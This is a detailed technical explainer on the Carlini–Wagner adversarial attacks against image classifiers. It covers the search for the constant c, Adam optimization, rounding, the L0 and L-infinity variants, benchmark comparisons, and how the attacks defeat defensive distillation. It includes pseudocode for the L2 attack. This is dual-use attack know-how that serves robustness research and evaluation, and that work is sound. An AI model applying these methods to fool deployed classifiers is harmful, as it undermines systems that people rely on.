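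An attacker doesn't know this threshold in advance. Carlini's program starts at c = 0.001 and multiplies by 10 until an attempt succeeds. From then on it tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked. On the example, its nine steps go as follows:

| Step | c | Minimum at δ | Label changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | no |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | no |
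| 4 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | yes |
| 6 | 5.5 | 2 | yes |
| 7 | 3.25 | 2 | yes |
| 8 | 2.125 | 2 | yes |
| 9 | 1.5625 | 1.5625 | no |

The search ends with the threshold narrowed to between 1.5625 and 2.125. Its precision depends on where the threshold is. If the threshold were 5,000, the first success would come at step 8, with c = 10,000, leaving one step to refine it. If even c = 100,000 fails at step 9, the attack reports no adversarial example. The scale of the logits alone can cause this, because dividing them all by a million leaves every label unchanged but makes the required c a million times larger.

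In the example, the threshold is the slope of the squared distance at the boundary, 4, divided by the slope of the loss, 2. The same ratio applies to an image whose closest adversarial example lies at distance d, provided no pixel is at its limit there:

$$c \approx \frac{2d}{\|\nabla f\|}$$

Both quantities differ from image to image, so one fixed c won't work for a whole test set. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and that networks trained on adversarial examples often required a higher c.

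### Why too large a c still hurts

Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST with f6. The attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but above 1 the distortion grew with c. To keep the distortion low, an attacker therefore has to search for a small c that works, whereas in the example every c above the threshold gave the same answer.

Part of the trouble comes from taking finite steps. In the example, plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 and c = 2.125 increases δ gradually until it crosses the boundary on the thirteenth step, at 2.01. With c = 100, the first step takes δ to 20. It then shrinks by a fifth at each step until it drops below 2, and the next step pushes it far out again. The smallest adversarial value it ever reaches is 2.15. Adam limits the size of each jump but has a related problem. The gradients are about 200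 on the way to the boundary, but just beyond it the distance term supplies a gradient of only 4. Because Adam divides by the recent typical gradient size, the first steps back are about 50 times shorter than the steps out.

The more serious damage, which occurs only in more than one dimension, is that the first steps lower f at the expense of distance, as they did with the probability losses. This would do no harm if the loss were perfectly linear, because the steepest direction would also be the shortest way to the boundary. But a network's loss is curved, so the steepest direction at the original image can lead to a part of the target region that is farther away than another. When c is near the threshold, from the first step on the distance term penalizes each change, and the optimizer drops changes that lower f too little.

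Carlini and Wagner therefore use the smallest c that works. For a given image, this c gave a distance within 5% of the shortest that any c gave 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time. It's a good rule, but the comparison leaves out any error common to all values of c, such as a nearby adversarial example that the optimizer misses every time.

### Is the penalty form really equivalent?

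Carlini and Wagner give no proof that some c gives the penalty form and the constrained problem the same best solution, and for a non-convex problem the claim is not obvious. A textbook Lagrangian, which adds a multiple of the constraint with no cut-off, can fail here. Let δ run from 0 to 3, and let the label change once 4 − δ² reaches zero, at δ = 2. Without a cut-off the attack would minimize

$$\delta^2 + c\,(4-\delta^2) = (1-c)\,\delta^2 + 4c$$

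For c below 1 the minimum is at δ = 0, for c above 1 it is at δ = 3, and at c = 1 every δ is equally good. No value of c singles out the right answer, δ = 2. Replacing 4 − δ² with max(4 − δ², 0) moves the minimum to δ = 2 for every c above 1. Zhang and colleagues describe the Carlini–Wagner attack as a Lagrangian method, but it works in a case like this because of the cut-off at 0.

Optimization theory calls penalties of this kind exact penalties. Li, Jiang and Jiang (2026) set out the classical conditions under which they work in *Solving Chance Constrained Programs via a Penalty based Difference of Convex Approach*. The slope of the distance term must be bounded, as it is for squared distance on a bounded range. There must also be a number K such that every image with loss f lies within K·f of some image that meets the constraint. Then every c above some finite value preserves the best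 solution, even if the loss is not convex. A theorem in *Norm-Cone Conjugation for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) gives a sufficient value for c, which is K times the steepest slope of the distance term. In the first example, with δ limited to the range from 0 to 3, the steepest slope is 6 and K is ½, so the theorem guarantees success from c = 3, while the true threshold is 2.

The second condition excludes some functions that Carlini and Wagner allow. They require only that f be zero or negative exactly when the label is t, and max(2 − δ, 0)² meets that requirement. But δ² + c(2 − δ)² has its minimum at δ = 2c/(1 + c), which is 1.82 for c = 10 and 1.98 for c = 100. The minimum stays below 2 for every finite c because the loss flattens out just before the boundary. Their claim that the result holds for any such f is therefore false.

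This is true for the loss Carlini and Wagner chose and the networks they trained. The function a ReLU network computes is made of finitely many linear pieces, and so is its margin loss. Such a loss can't flatten out gradually as it approaches zero, so a suitable K exists as long as some legal image has the label t.

The equivalence concerns the best solution, though, which the attack cannot be sure to find. Li and colleagues also state a local version of the theorem, which says that once c is large enough, any local minimum of the constrained problem is also a local minimum of the penalty form. Raising c therefore doesn't remove these local minima, where an optimizer can get stuck.

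Binary search has a similar gap between theory and practice. Let x₁ and x₂ be exact minimizers for c₁ < c₂, with distances D₁ and D₂ and losses f₁ and f₂. Each is at least as good as the other for its own constant:

$$D_1+c_1f_1\le D_2+c_1f_2,\qquad D_2+c_2f_2\le D_1+c_2f_1$$

Adding the two inequalities gives (c₂ − c₁)(f₂ − f₁) ≤ 0, so the loss can't rise as c grows. If one c works, every larger one does too, as binary search requires. But gradient descent doesn't find exact minimizers, so on a real network the attack may succeed at c = 3 and fail at c = 5, and the search may then discard a range that contains a better value.

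The attack in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* adjusts c during a single run instead of holding it fixed, raising it while the image keeps its label and lowering it once the label changes.

### Running the optimizer

For each c, Carlini and Wagner run up to 10,000 iterations of Adam. They also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, and got results of identical quality, only more slowly. Adam keeps two running averages for every variable, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient's square. With the usual settings, which *attack_cw.py*, an L-infinity version of the attack, writes out in full, the update is

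$$m \leftarrow 0.9m+0.1g,\quad v\leftarrow 0.999v+0.001g^2,\quad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

Here η is the learning rate, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. In 92% of cases, Adam got to 95% of the optimum within 1,000 iterations. Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 "for completeness", so most of the computing time goes into a small improvement.

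Carlini's program has an option to stop early. After each 10% of the iterations, it compares the total loss with the value at the previous check and ends the run if the loss hasn't fallen by at least 0.01%. The total covers every image in the batch, so one image still improving can keep the optimizer running on hundreds of finished ones.

At every iteration, the program checks whether the current image has the target label with the required lead and whether it is closer to the original than any earlier success. It returns the closest success from all nine values of c rather than the image on which Adam finishes. With a working c, the iterates hover around the boundary, and the last one may be on the wrong side. Keeping the closest success also means that a poor choice of c late in the search can't replace a better result with a worse one. When adjusting c, the program counts a run as a success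 if any of its iterates had the target label.

For each new c, the attack resets w to the original image and Adam's averages to zero. If the user asks for ten or more search steps, the last one uses the smallest c known to work, or 10¹⁰ if none has worked. The programmer of *attack_cw.py* copied this rule with a note to find out why it is useful. According to a comment in another port, *cw.py*, the rule ensures that the attack tries the largest c at least once. This matters only if every earlier step has failed, because after a success the last step mostly repeats an earlier one.

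Carlini and Wagner also describe starting from several random points to escape local minima. They draw each point uniformly from a ball centered on the original image, with a radius equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, half of the points are more than 99.9% of the radius away from the center. A restart therefore begins about as far from the original image as the closest known adversarial example, in a random direction.

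It is doubtful how much random restarts help. Carlini and colleagues compared the attack with provably closest adversarial examples on a small MNIST network and found that random steps before the descent did "not help significantly". Gradient descent did reach the closest example when it started with a small step toward it, but random steps seldom went in that direction. When the attack performed poorly on an image with one target label, it often did so with many others. These tests used L1 and L-infinity distances, so they are only indirect evidence about L2. The released *l2_attack.py* has no random restarts.

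### Rounding to 256 levels

The optimizer treats a pixel as a real number, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem first and then round 255x' to the nearest integer. Because the attack minimizes the change, its result sits just past the decision boundary, and rounding can easily move it back across.

The effect of rounding depends on the dataset. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues measured an average targeted distortion of 1.95, which is about 18 levels per pixel when spread evenly over 784 pixels, so a rounding error of half a level hardly matters. On CIFAR-10, the average of 0.28 comes to 1.3 levels per color value. On ImageNet, the untargeted attack's average of 0.47, spread evenly over 268,203 values, is less than a quarter of a level, so rounding would restore the original image. Real changes are uneven, so some survive,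 but rounding can still erase much of the perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner write that rounding "will slightly degrade the quality" of an example. They fix this with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time until the attack works again. The search never failed, and all the success rates they report for their attacks include it. Earlier attacks needed this step less because they made larger changes to the image. For example, a fast gradient sign attack with ε = 0.1 moves each pixel by about 25 levels.

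Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, object to the word "slightly", which they trace to results on MNIST. They analyzed 35 attack methods and found that rounding affects 29 of them. When they tested 20 open-source tools, 14 were less successful if they had to produce images with whole-number pixel values. For eight of them the success rate fell by more than 50 percentage points, in some cases from 100% to 10%. These results don't contradict the figures of Carlini and Wagner, who repaired their images before counting successes. But the released L2 program returns the unrounded image without repairing it, so the problem matters to anyone who uses it.

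As an alternative to greedy repair, *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) treats the choice of levels as an optimization problem. In its simplest version, each of the n values may go up or down to the neighboring level, which gives 2ⁿ possible images. Plain rounding picks one of these without checking the classifier's output.

### The complete algorithm and its cost

The pseudocode below follows Carlini's program for a single image and adds the rounding step from the paper. Carlini and Wagner don't specify how the greedy search picks its next pixel, so the rule here is one natural choice.

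```
INPUT    image x with values from 0 to 1, target label t, logits Z
SETTINGS kappa = 0, search steps = 9, iterations = 10000,
         learning rate = 0.01, first c = 0.001

w0 = arctanh(0.9999995 * (2x - 1))
x0 = (tanh(w0) + 1) / 2
low = 0,  high = none,  c = 0.001
best = none,  best_dist = infinity

REPEAT 9 times:
    w = w0                        (a restart would use a random point)
    reset Adam's two averages to zero
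    found = false,  previous = infinity

    FOR i = 0 to 9999:
        x' = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2
        j  = class other than t with the highest logit at x'
        gap  = Z(x')_j - Z(x')_t
        dist = sum of (x' - x0)^2
        loss = dist + c * max(gap + kappa, 0)

        IF early stopping is on and i is a multiple of 1000:
            IF loss > 0.9999 * previous: leave the FOR loop
            previous = loss

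        IF gap <= -kappa:
            found = true
            IF dist < best_dist: best = x',  best_dist = dist

        g = 2 * (x' - x0)
        IF gap + kappa > 0:
            g = g + c * (gradient of Z_j - gradient of Z_t)
        w = Adam step on w with gradient g * 2x'(1 - x')

    IF found: high = c   ELSE: low = c
    IF high = none: c = 10 * c   ELSE: c = (low + high) / 2

IF best = none: report failure
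q = 255 * best, rounded to whole numbers
WHILE the label of q/255 is not t:
    try moving single values of q up or down by one level,
        staying within 0 to 255
    keep the move that lowers Z_j - Z_t the most
RETURN q/255
```

Each iteration of the inner loop takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Nine steps of 10,000 iterations each take 90,000 gradient evaluations for one image and one target label. Targeting all nine wrong labels of an MNIST digit, as the best-case and worst-case figures require, takes 810,000. Each restart from a new random point adds to the total.

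Early stopping saves a good part of this. Rony and colleagues ran the untargeted attack on 1,000 images from each dataset, using a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card and starting the search at c = 0.01. For comparison they ran their own attack, which needs no search for c, with 1,000 iterations:

| Dataset | C&W gradients per image | C&W time | C&W mean L2 | Rony and colleagues' time | Their mean L2 |
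|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54,007 | 14 minutes | 1.396 | 15 seconds | 1.424 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36,009 | 30 minutes | 0.154 | 48 seconds | 0.148 |
| ImageNet | 21,309 | 35 hours | 0.469 | 1.6 hours | 0.362 |

The attack takes about two minutes per ImageNet image, which is no obstacle to an attacker who wants to alter one picture. Carlini and Wagner likewise say that none of their attacks takes more than a few minutes per image, though their L2 attack is typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. The running time matters more to someone who wants to test many networks or generate fresh adversarial examples at every step of training. Even with its longer search, the attack produced ImageNet examples that were 30% farther from the originals than those of the faster attack.

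Cutting the budget without changing the method works badly. With c fixed and only 100 iterations, the targeted attack on MNIST reached the hardest label for 31.7% of images. Splitting the 100 iterations among four values of c raised that to 69.9%, but the average distortion was 5.01, compared with 2.54 for the full attack, which always succeeded. Many users choose a budget in between. Baidu (2019), for example, set the default in its robustness toolkit to five steps of 1,000 iterations. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks, allows 2,000 queries, at most a fifth of what the original settings allow for a single value of c.

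## The L0 and L-infinity attacks, and the results of all three on undefended networks

The L2 attack works because the gradient of squared distance pulls each changed pixel back toward its original value. The number of changed pixels (L0) and the largest single change (L-infinity) have no such gradient, so Carlini and Wagner solve a series of easier problems for these two distances, tightening a restriction after each success. The L0 attack shrinks the set of pixels that may change, and the L-infinity attack lowers the threshold above which changes are penalized.

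### L0: eliminating pixels

Suppose an attack has changed one pixel by 0.3. Reducing that change to 0.001 leaves the L0 distance at 1, and the distance drops to 0 only when the pixel returns to exactly its original value. Because the distance is constant between such jumps, its gradient is zero wherever it exists, and an optimizer can't use it to find which pixels to restore.

The L0 attack uses the L2 attack to find those pixels:

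1. Run the L2 attack, letting only the pixels in an allowed set change. At the start the set contains every pixel.
2. At the resulting adversarial example x + δ, compute the gradient g of the loss f and score each pixel by g_i·δ_i.
3. Freeze the least useful pixel at its original value for the rest of the attack.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, then return the last adversarial example it found.

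The gradient g_i measures how fast the loss changes with pixel i, and δ_i is how far that pixel has moved. Their product estimates how much of the reduction in the loss came from that pixel.

The L0 attack starts c at a very low value such as 10⁻⁴ and doubles it until the L2 attack succeeds, instead of using binary search. It gives up if c exceeds a limit such as 10¹⁰. Each round starts from the previous round's solution rather than from the original image. This saves most of the iterations, because freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution only slightly.

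Here is one round on an image of five pixels. At the original image, the target class is 3.25 logits behind the strongest other class, and this margin changes linearly with the pixels. The closest adversarial example by L2 distance is:

| Pixel | Original value | Gradient g | Change δ | g·δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −4 | 0.40 | −1.60 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −3 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 2 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
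| 4 | 0.50 | −1 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 0.95 | −5 | 0.05 | −0.25 |

The products add up to −3.25, exactly enough to bring the target level. Pixel 4 contributes least, so the attack freezes it. Slightly larger changes to pixels 1, 2 and 3 make up for the loss, and the L2 distance rises only from 0.550 to 0.559. Pixel 5 changed less than pixel 4, but only because it reached pure white. Freezing it instead would raise the distance to 0.593. Carlini and Wagner tried the simpler rule of freezing the pixel with the smallest change, which made the L0 distance 1.5 times as high.

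Later rounds freeze pixel 5 and then pixel 3, leaving pixels 1 and 2 with changes of 0.52 and 0.39. When the attack also freezes pixel 2, pixel 1 can supply at most 3.2 of the 3.25 logits needed, so the L2 attack fails and the final L0 distance is 2.

### Gaps between the printed rule and working code

The paper's rule is to freeze the pixel with the smallest g_i·δ_i. Taken literally, that is pixel 1, the most useful of the five, because useful changes have negative products. The rule makes sense only if "smallest" refers to the absolute value of the product. Villalba (2020) implements it this way in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_l0*, an independent version of the program that multiplies the absolute gradient by the absolute change.

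With κ = 0, the margin loss is flat once the target class leads, so its gradient at a finished adversarial example is zero for every pixel. The scores in the table avoid this by using the margin without its cut-off. Villalba's program instead takes the gradient of the whole objective. After a success, only the distance term has a slope, so the program's scores depend mostly on how far each pixel moved, much like the simpler rule that made the L0 distance 1.5 times as high.

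Freezing one pixel per round would be slow. Getting from 784 pixels to 16 would take 768 rounds, and an image for Inception v3 has 89,401 pixels. According to comments in Villalba's program, Carlini's code can freeze several pixels per round. Each round stops at the first pixel whose score exceeds 0.01, or once the number frozen reaches 0.3 times the square root of the current L0 distance. The second limit allows 9 pixels when 784 differ from the original and 2 when 16 do. Villalba loosened both limits because the original score limit let the attack remove only one sample at a time from speech recordings.

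Carlini and Wagner describe the final set of pixels as minimal but possibly not the minimum. A set is minimal if no single pixel can be removed from it, and the attack doesn't guarantee this. The loop stops as soon as the lowest-scoring pixel turns out to be necessary, without testing whether any other pixel could be removed. It also never unfreezes a pixel, so it can't undo an early mistake.

### Shrinking a set instead of growing one

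JSMA works in the opposite direction, adding pixels two at a time to a set that starts empty. It chooses them by their derivatives alone, without considering how far each pixel can still move. In the example, this criterion would favor pixel 5, which has the steepest gradient but can contribute only 0.25 logits. The elimination loop scores a pixel after the L2 attack has determined how far to move it.

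Newer measurements support using the gradient to choose which pixels to remove rather than which to add. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared the gradient's predictions with the true effect of adding or removing single pixels during an attack. Its removal score is the same product, g_i·δ_i, with the sign reversed. On four ImageNet networks hardened against attacks, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for removals and 0.06 to 0.12 for additions. On two of those networks, adding a pixel from the top 0.1% of candidates made the attack harder on average, although the gradient predicted it would help.

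The advantage doesn't hold for every network. On seven of twelve CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation for removals was at most 0.25. The measurements also come from a different attack, which sets each added pixel to an extreme value, so they don't directly test the Carlini–Wagner loop.

### L-infinity: lowering a ceiling

The L-infinity distance has a gradient almost everywhere, but the gradient is nonzero only for the pixel with the largest change. Carlini and Wagner first tried minimizing c·f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞ and got very poor results, because gradient descent kept switching between two pixels whose changes were nearly equal.

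Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, c·f falls by 0.5 for each unit added to either change, and the step size is 0.1. The distance term has a slope of 1 for the first pixel, which has the larger change, and 0 for the second. So the first change shrinks by 0.05 to 0.45, while the second grows by 0.05 to 0.54. The second change is now larger, so the next step returns them to 0.50 and 0.49. The optimizer repeats this cycle forever, although changing both pixels by 0.495 would give the same c·f at a smaller L-infinity distance.

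The solution is to penalize every change above a ceiling τ at the same time:

$$\text{minimize } c\cdot f(x+\delta)+\sum_i (\delta_i-\tau)^+$$

With τ = 0.4, both pixels in the example have a slope of 1, so both changes shrink by 0.05 in the first step. Changes below τ are not penalized, so the optimizer can increase them to compensate for reducing the largest ones.

The attack starts with τ = 1, where the penalty can't apply because no pixel can change by more than 1. Whenever it finds an adversarial example with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. Otherwise it stops. As in the L0 attack, c starts very low and doubles until the attack succeeds. τ takes 18 rounds to fall below 0.16, the average distance the attack reached on MNIST, and 42 to fall below 0.013, the average on CIFAR-10. Because τ shrinks by 10% at a time, the result can be up to 11%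 larger than the smallest possible change, even with a perfect optimizer.

As printed, the penalty lacks an absolute value. If a pixel gets darker by 0.6, δ_i is −0.6, so (δ_i − τ)⁺ is zero and the change isn't penalized. An attack that followed this formula could darken pixels without limit, which doesn't fit the small distances in the paper. *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf* (Villalba, 2020) penalizes |δ_i| − τ, as the attack requires.

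Villalba's program also shortens the schedule for lowering τ. After each success, it sets τ to the largest change made, if that is smaller than τ, and then multiplies τ by 0.9. It stops when τ reaches 1/256, about one brightness level. The program averages the penalty over the pixels instead of summing it, so a given c gives the loss far more weight than in the printed formula.

### The comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10

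Carlini and Wagner tested the three attacks on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. They wrote their own versions of DeepFool and the two gradient sign methods. For both gradient sign methods, they searched for the smallest ε that worked, and they fixed the iterative method's step at 1/256. For JSMA, they took the version in CleverHans, a public library of attacks, and made it 50 times faster. They counted an attack as successful if it produced the target label, however large the change to the image.

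The table gives mean distances over successful attempts, with success rates in brackets where they fall below 100%. JSMA-Z uses the logits, and JSMA-F uses the softmax outputs. DeepFool can't target a chosen label, so it appears only in the best case.

| Attack | MNIST best | MNIST average | MNIST worst | CIFAR-10 best | CIFAR-10 average | CIFAR-10 worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L0** | | | | | | |
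| Carlini–Wagner | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA-Z | 20 | 56 | 180 (98%) | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA-F | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |
| **L2** | | | | | | |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | 2.11 | – | – | 0.85 | – | – |
| **L-infinity** | | | | | | |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.22 | 0.26 (42%) | – (0%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |
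| Iterative gradient sign | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

The gains are largest for L0. In the average case on MNIST, the new attack changes 16 pixels, or 2% of the image, compared with 45 for the better JSMA variant. JSMA's inventors reported a lower average because they used a different network and limited how many pixels the attack could change. On both datasets, the new attack's lead over JSMA grows as the target gets harder to reach.

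The L2 figures for MNIST are close to 1.39, 1.86 and 2.46, which are the square roots of the figures for the best loss function in the earlier comparison. This is further evidence that the earlier table lists squared distances.

Carlini and Wagner describe the L0 changes to MNIST digits as noticeable, nearly all of the L2 changes as invisible, and a few of the L-infinity changes as visible. Turning a 7 into a 6 was perhaps the hardest case under all three distances. They also started from an all-black image and targeted each digit in turn. None of the target digits is recognizable in the resulting images, whereas a person could clearly recognize 0, 2, 3 and 5 when JSMA's inventors ran the same test with their attack.

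### The comparison on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner used 1,000 images that Inception v3 classified correctly. Blanks mark attacks that failed or couldn't aim at a target.

| Attack | Untargeted | Average case | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| JSMA, both variants | – | – | – |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| DeepFool | 0.91 | – | – |
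| Carlini–Wagner L-infinity | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.004 | 0.064 (2%) | – |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.004 | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |

The column headings don't quite match the text, which describes the best and worst cases over 100 randomly chosen targets. If "untargeted" means the best of those 100, the sample includes an image's easiest target label only about one time in ten. The 0.32 for L2 would then overstate the distance to the nearest wrong label, so the advantage over DeepFool's 0.91 would be larger than the table shows.

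JSMA fails on ImageNet because it requires too much computation. At every step it compares all pairs among 268,203 color values, which takes about 2³⁶ operations. Without the pairs, its success rate drops sharply, so Carlini and Wagner recorded it as always failing. They call their L0 attack the first published attack that can cause targeted misclassification on ImageNet. That can be true only of L0 attacks, since in their table the iterative gradient sign method reaches a random target 99% of the time.

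On ImageNet, the L0 attack changes 410 pixels on average, far more than on MNIST but only 0.46% of the image. The average L2 distance is 0.96, nearly three times the CIFAR-10 figure, but ImageNet images have many more color values. Spread evenly over those values, the change is about half a brightness level per value, compared with 1.5 levels on CIFAR-10 and 16 on MNIST. This fits Carlini and Wagner's observation that their attacks do better as the classification task gets harder.

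The three L-infinity attacks all have a figure of 0.004 in the untargeted column because they reach the smallest possible change to a valid image, which is one brightness level (1/255, or 0.0039). The identical figures therefore don't show that the attacks are equally good.

Carlini and Wagner also write that they can give an ImageNet picture any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes its value by one level. But the average distance for a random target is 0.006, or about 1.5 levels, so one level isn't enough for every image and label. Their introduction presents the result more cautiously, as an extreme example.

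### Are the attacks never worse?

According to the abstract of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness*, the attacks are "often much more effective (and never worse)" than earlier ones. One result in the tables contradicts this. In the best case on CIFAR-10, both iterative gradient sign and the new L-infinity attack always succeed, but the first needs a change of 0.0078 and the second needs 0.0092, which is 18% more. The difference is about a third of a brightness level, and the coarse steps in τ may explain part of it.

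In the other five comparisons on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new attack's L-infinity distances are 7% to 17% smaller than those of iterative gradient sign. On ImageNet, the size of the advantage is uncertain because the averages are printed as 0.006 and 0.01, and the second could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015 before rounding. The paper's results section more fairly describes the L-infinity attacks as comparable in quality to earlier work, with a higher success rate, though the gain over iterative gradient sign is only one or two percentage points on ImageNet.

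The evidence for L0 and L2 is much stronger. Carlini and Wagner report that their attacks reduce distortion by a factor of 2 to 10 compared with the best earlier attacks. In the tables, the factor ranges from 1.6 for L2 on MNIST to about 6 for the hardest L0 targets on CIFAR-10. It reaches 10 only against the weaker JSMA variant.

### Running time

Finding smaller distortions takes more computation. Carlini and Wagner found their L0 attack 2 to 10 times slower than their accelerated JSMA, which makes it roughly 5 to 25 times faster than the original JSMA code. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it takes about as long as the L2 attack run from a single starting point, but it is substantially slower on ImageNet. The L-infinity attack also takes about as long as the L2 attack and is about 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign.

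Carlini and Wagner don't report exact running times because their programs were not equally optimized. Their L2 program attacks hundreds of images at once on a graphics card, which makes it 10 to 100 times faster, while their L0 and L-infinity programs aren't parallelized.

### Against newer attacks

Newer methods have overtaken both versions. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) name four consistently strong attacks across the different distances, none of them a Carlini–Wagner attack. Scionis and colleagues built their 2026 test ensembles from a pool that also leaves out the Carlini–Wagner attacks. Their L0 ensembles rely mainly on σ-zero, which replaces the pixel count with a smooth approximation that has a useful gradient. Their L-infinity ensembles rely mainly on three newer gradient methods.

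In later tests, iterative gradient sign has done better than the Carlini–Wagner L-infinity attack. *AttackBench* scored attacks on CIFAR-10 by how close they came to the best result of all attacks combined, which counts as 100%. Iterative gradient sign scored 94.6%, and the weakest version of the Carlini–Wagner L-infinity attack scored 62.5%. Another version reached 77% and 81% on two of the networks. The benchmark's limit of 2,000 passes through the network puts the Carlini–Wagner attack at a disadvantage, because the attack has to divide those passes among many values of τ and c. With 42 rounds, as on CIFAR-10 in 2016, each round would get about 24 steps.

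## Breaking defensive distillation

Defensive distillation changes how a network is trained but not its architecture. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) and reported that it cut JSMA's success rate on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner broke it twice in 2016. They found that the earlier attacks had failed largely because of rounding and that the adversarial examples still existed.

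### How the defense works

The defense adds one number, the temperature T, to the softmax function:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

An ordinary network has T = 1, and a higher temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 at T = 10. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the usual labels with the softmax at a high temperature T.
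2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at temperature T, and record its probabilities as "soft labels".
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a smaller one. Papernot and colleagues instead trained a second network of the same size on the first network's soft labels. A badly written 7 might get a soft label of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, so the second network also learns that the two digits look alike. They expected the soft labels to stop the network from fitting individual images too tightly and to make its output change more gradually around each one, which would leave an attacker with smaller gradients to follow.

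They supported this with the derivative of a class probability with respect to the pixels, which can be written as

$$\nabla F_i = \frac{F_i}{T}\Big(\nabla Z_i-\sum_l F_l\,\nabla Z_l\Big)$$

If the logits stay fixed, raising T makes this derivative smaller. Papernot and colleagues supposed that training would store this lower sensitivity in the network's weights, so that it would remain when T was set back to 1, but they wrote that this needed further formal analysis.

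The experiments looked convincing. For each network they ran JSMA on 100 images with all nine wrong labels as targets, allowing it to change at most 112 pixel values. The success rates fell steeply as the training temperature rose:

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

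Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The gradients shrank too, and at T = 100 the mean gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother model. They warned that other attacks, such as L-BFGS and fast gradient sign, might still work, but wrote that it was unclear how an attacker who knew about the defense could adapt to it.

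### What the temperature does to the logits

The argument from the derivative treats the logits as fixed, but training changes them. Suppose an ordinary network with logits Z fits the training data well. A network with logits 100·Z fits it equally well at T = 100, because the softmax divides the logits by 100. Training at a high temperature therefore tends to inflate the logits, and they stay inflated when the temperature returns to 1.

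Carlini and Wagner measured the effect on MNIST. The mean L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. The standard deviations were 6.4 and 457, so the size varies a lot from image to image. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found logits about 15 times larger in a network distilled at T = 30 to separate just two digits.

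Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so every label and decision boundary stays the same. Every adversarial example still works at the same distance from the original input. But the probabilities change. If the correct class's logit in a two-class network is 3 higher than the target's, the target's probability is 0.047. Scaling raises the gap to 300, which lowers that probability to about 5 × 10⁻¹³¹.

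A 32-bit floating-point number can't hold a value that small. The smallest positive one is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and anything below half of that rounds to zero. A class that trails the leader by g logits has a probability of at most e⁻ᵍ, which falls below the limit when

$$g > 150\,\ln 2 \approx 104$$

In 32-bit arithmetic, a class's probability rounds to zero when its logit is about 104 below the leading one, or about 87 below on hardware that treats the tiniest numbers as zero. The gap between two logits can't exceed the L1 norm of the logits. With a norm of 5.8, every class has at least 0.3% of the leading class's probability, so nothing rounds to zero. With a norm of 482, gaps above 104 are easy to reach, and Carlini and Wagner report that the probabilities of the other classes were zero in most cases. The gradients of those probabilities are then zero too. Papernot and colleagues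 also computed in 32 bits, and their threshold of 10⁻⁴⁰ is below the range that 32-bit numbers can represent at full precision.

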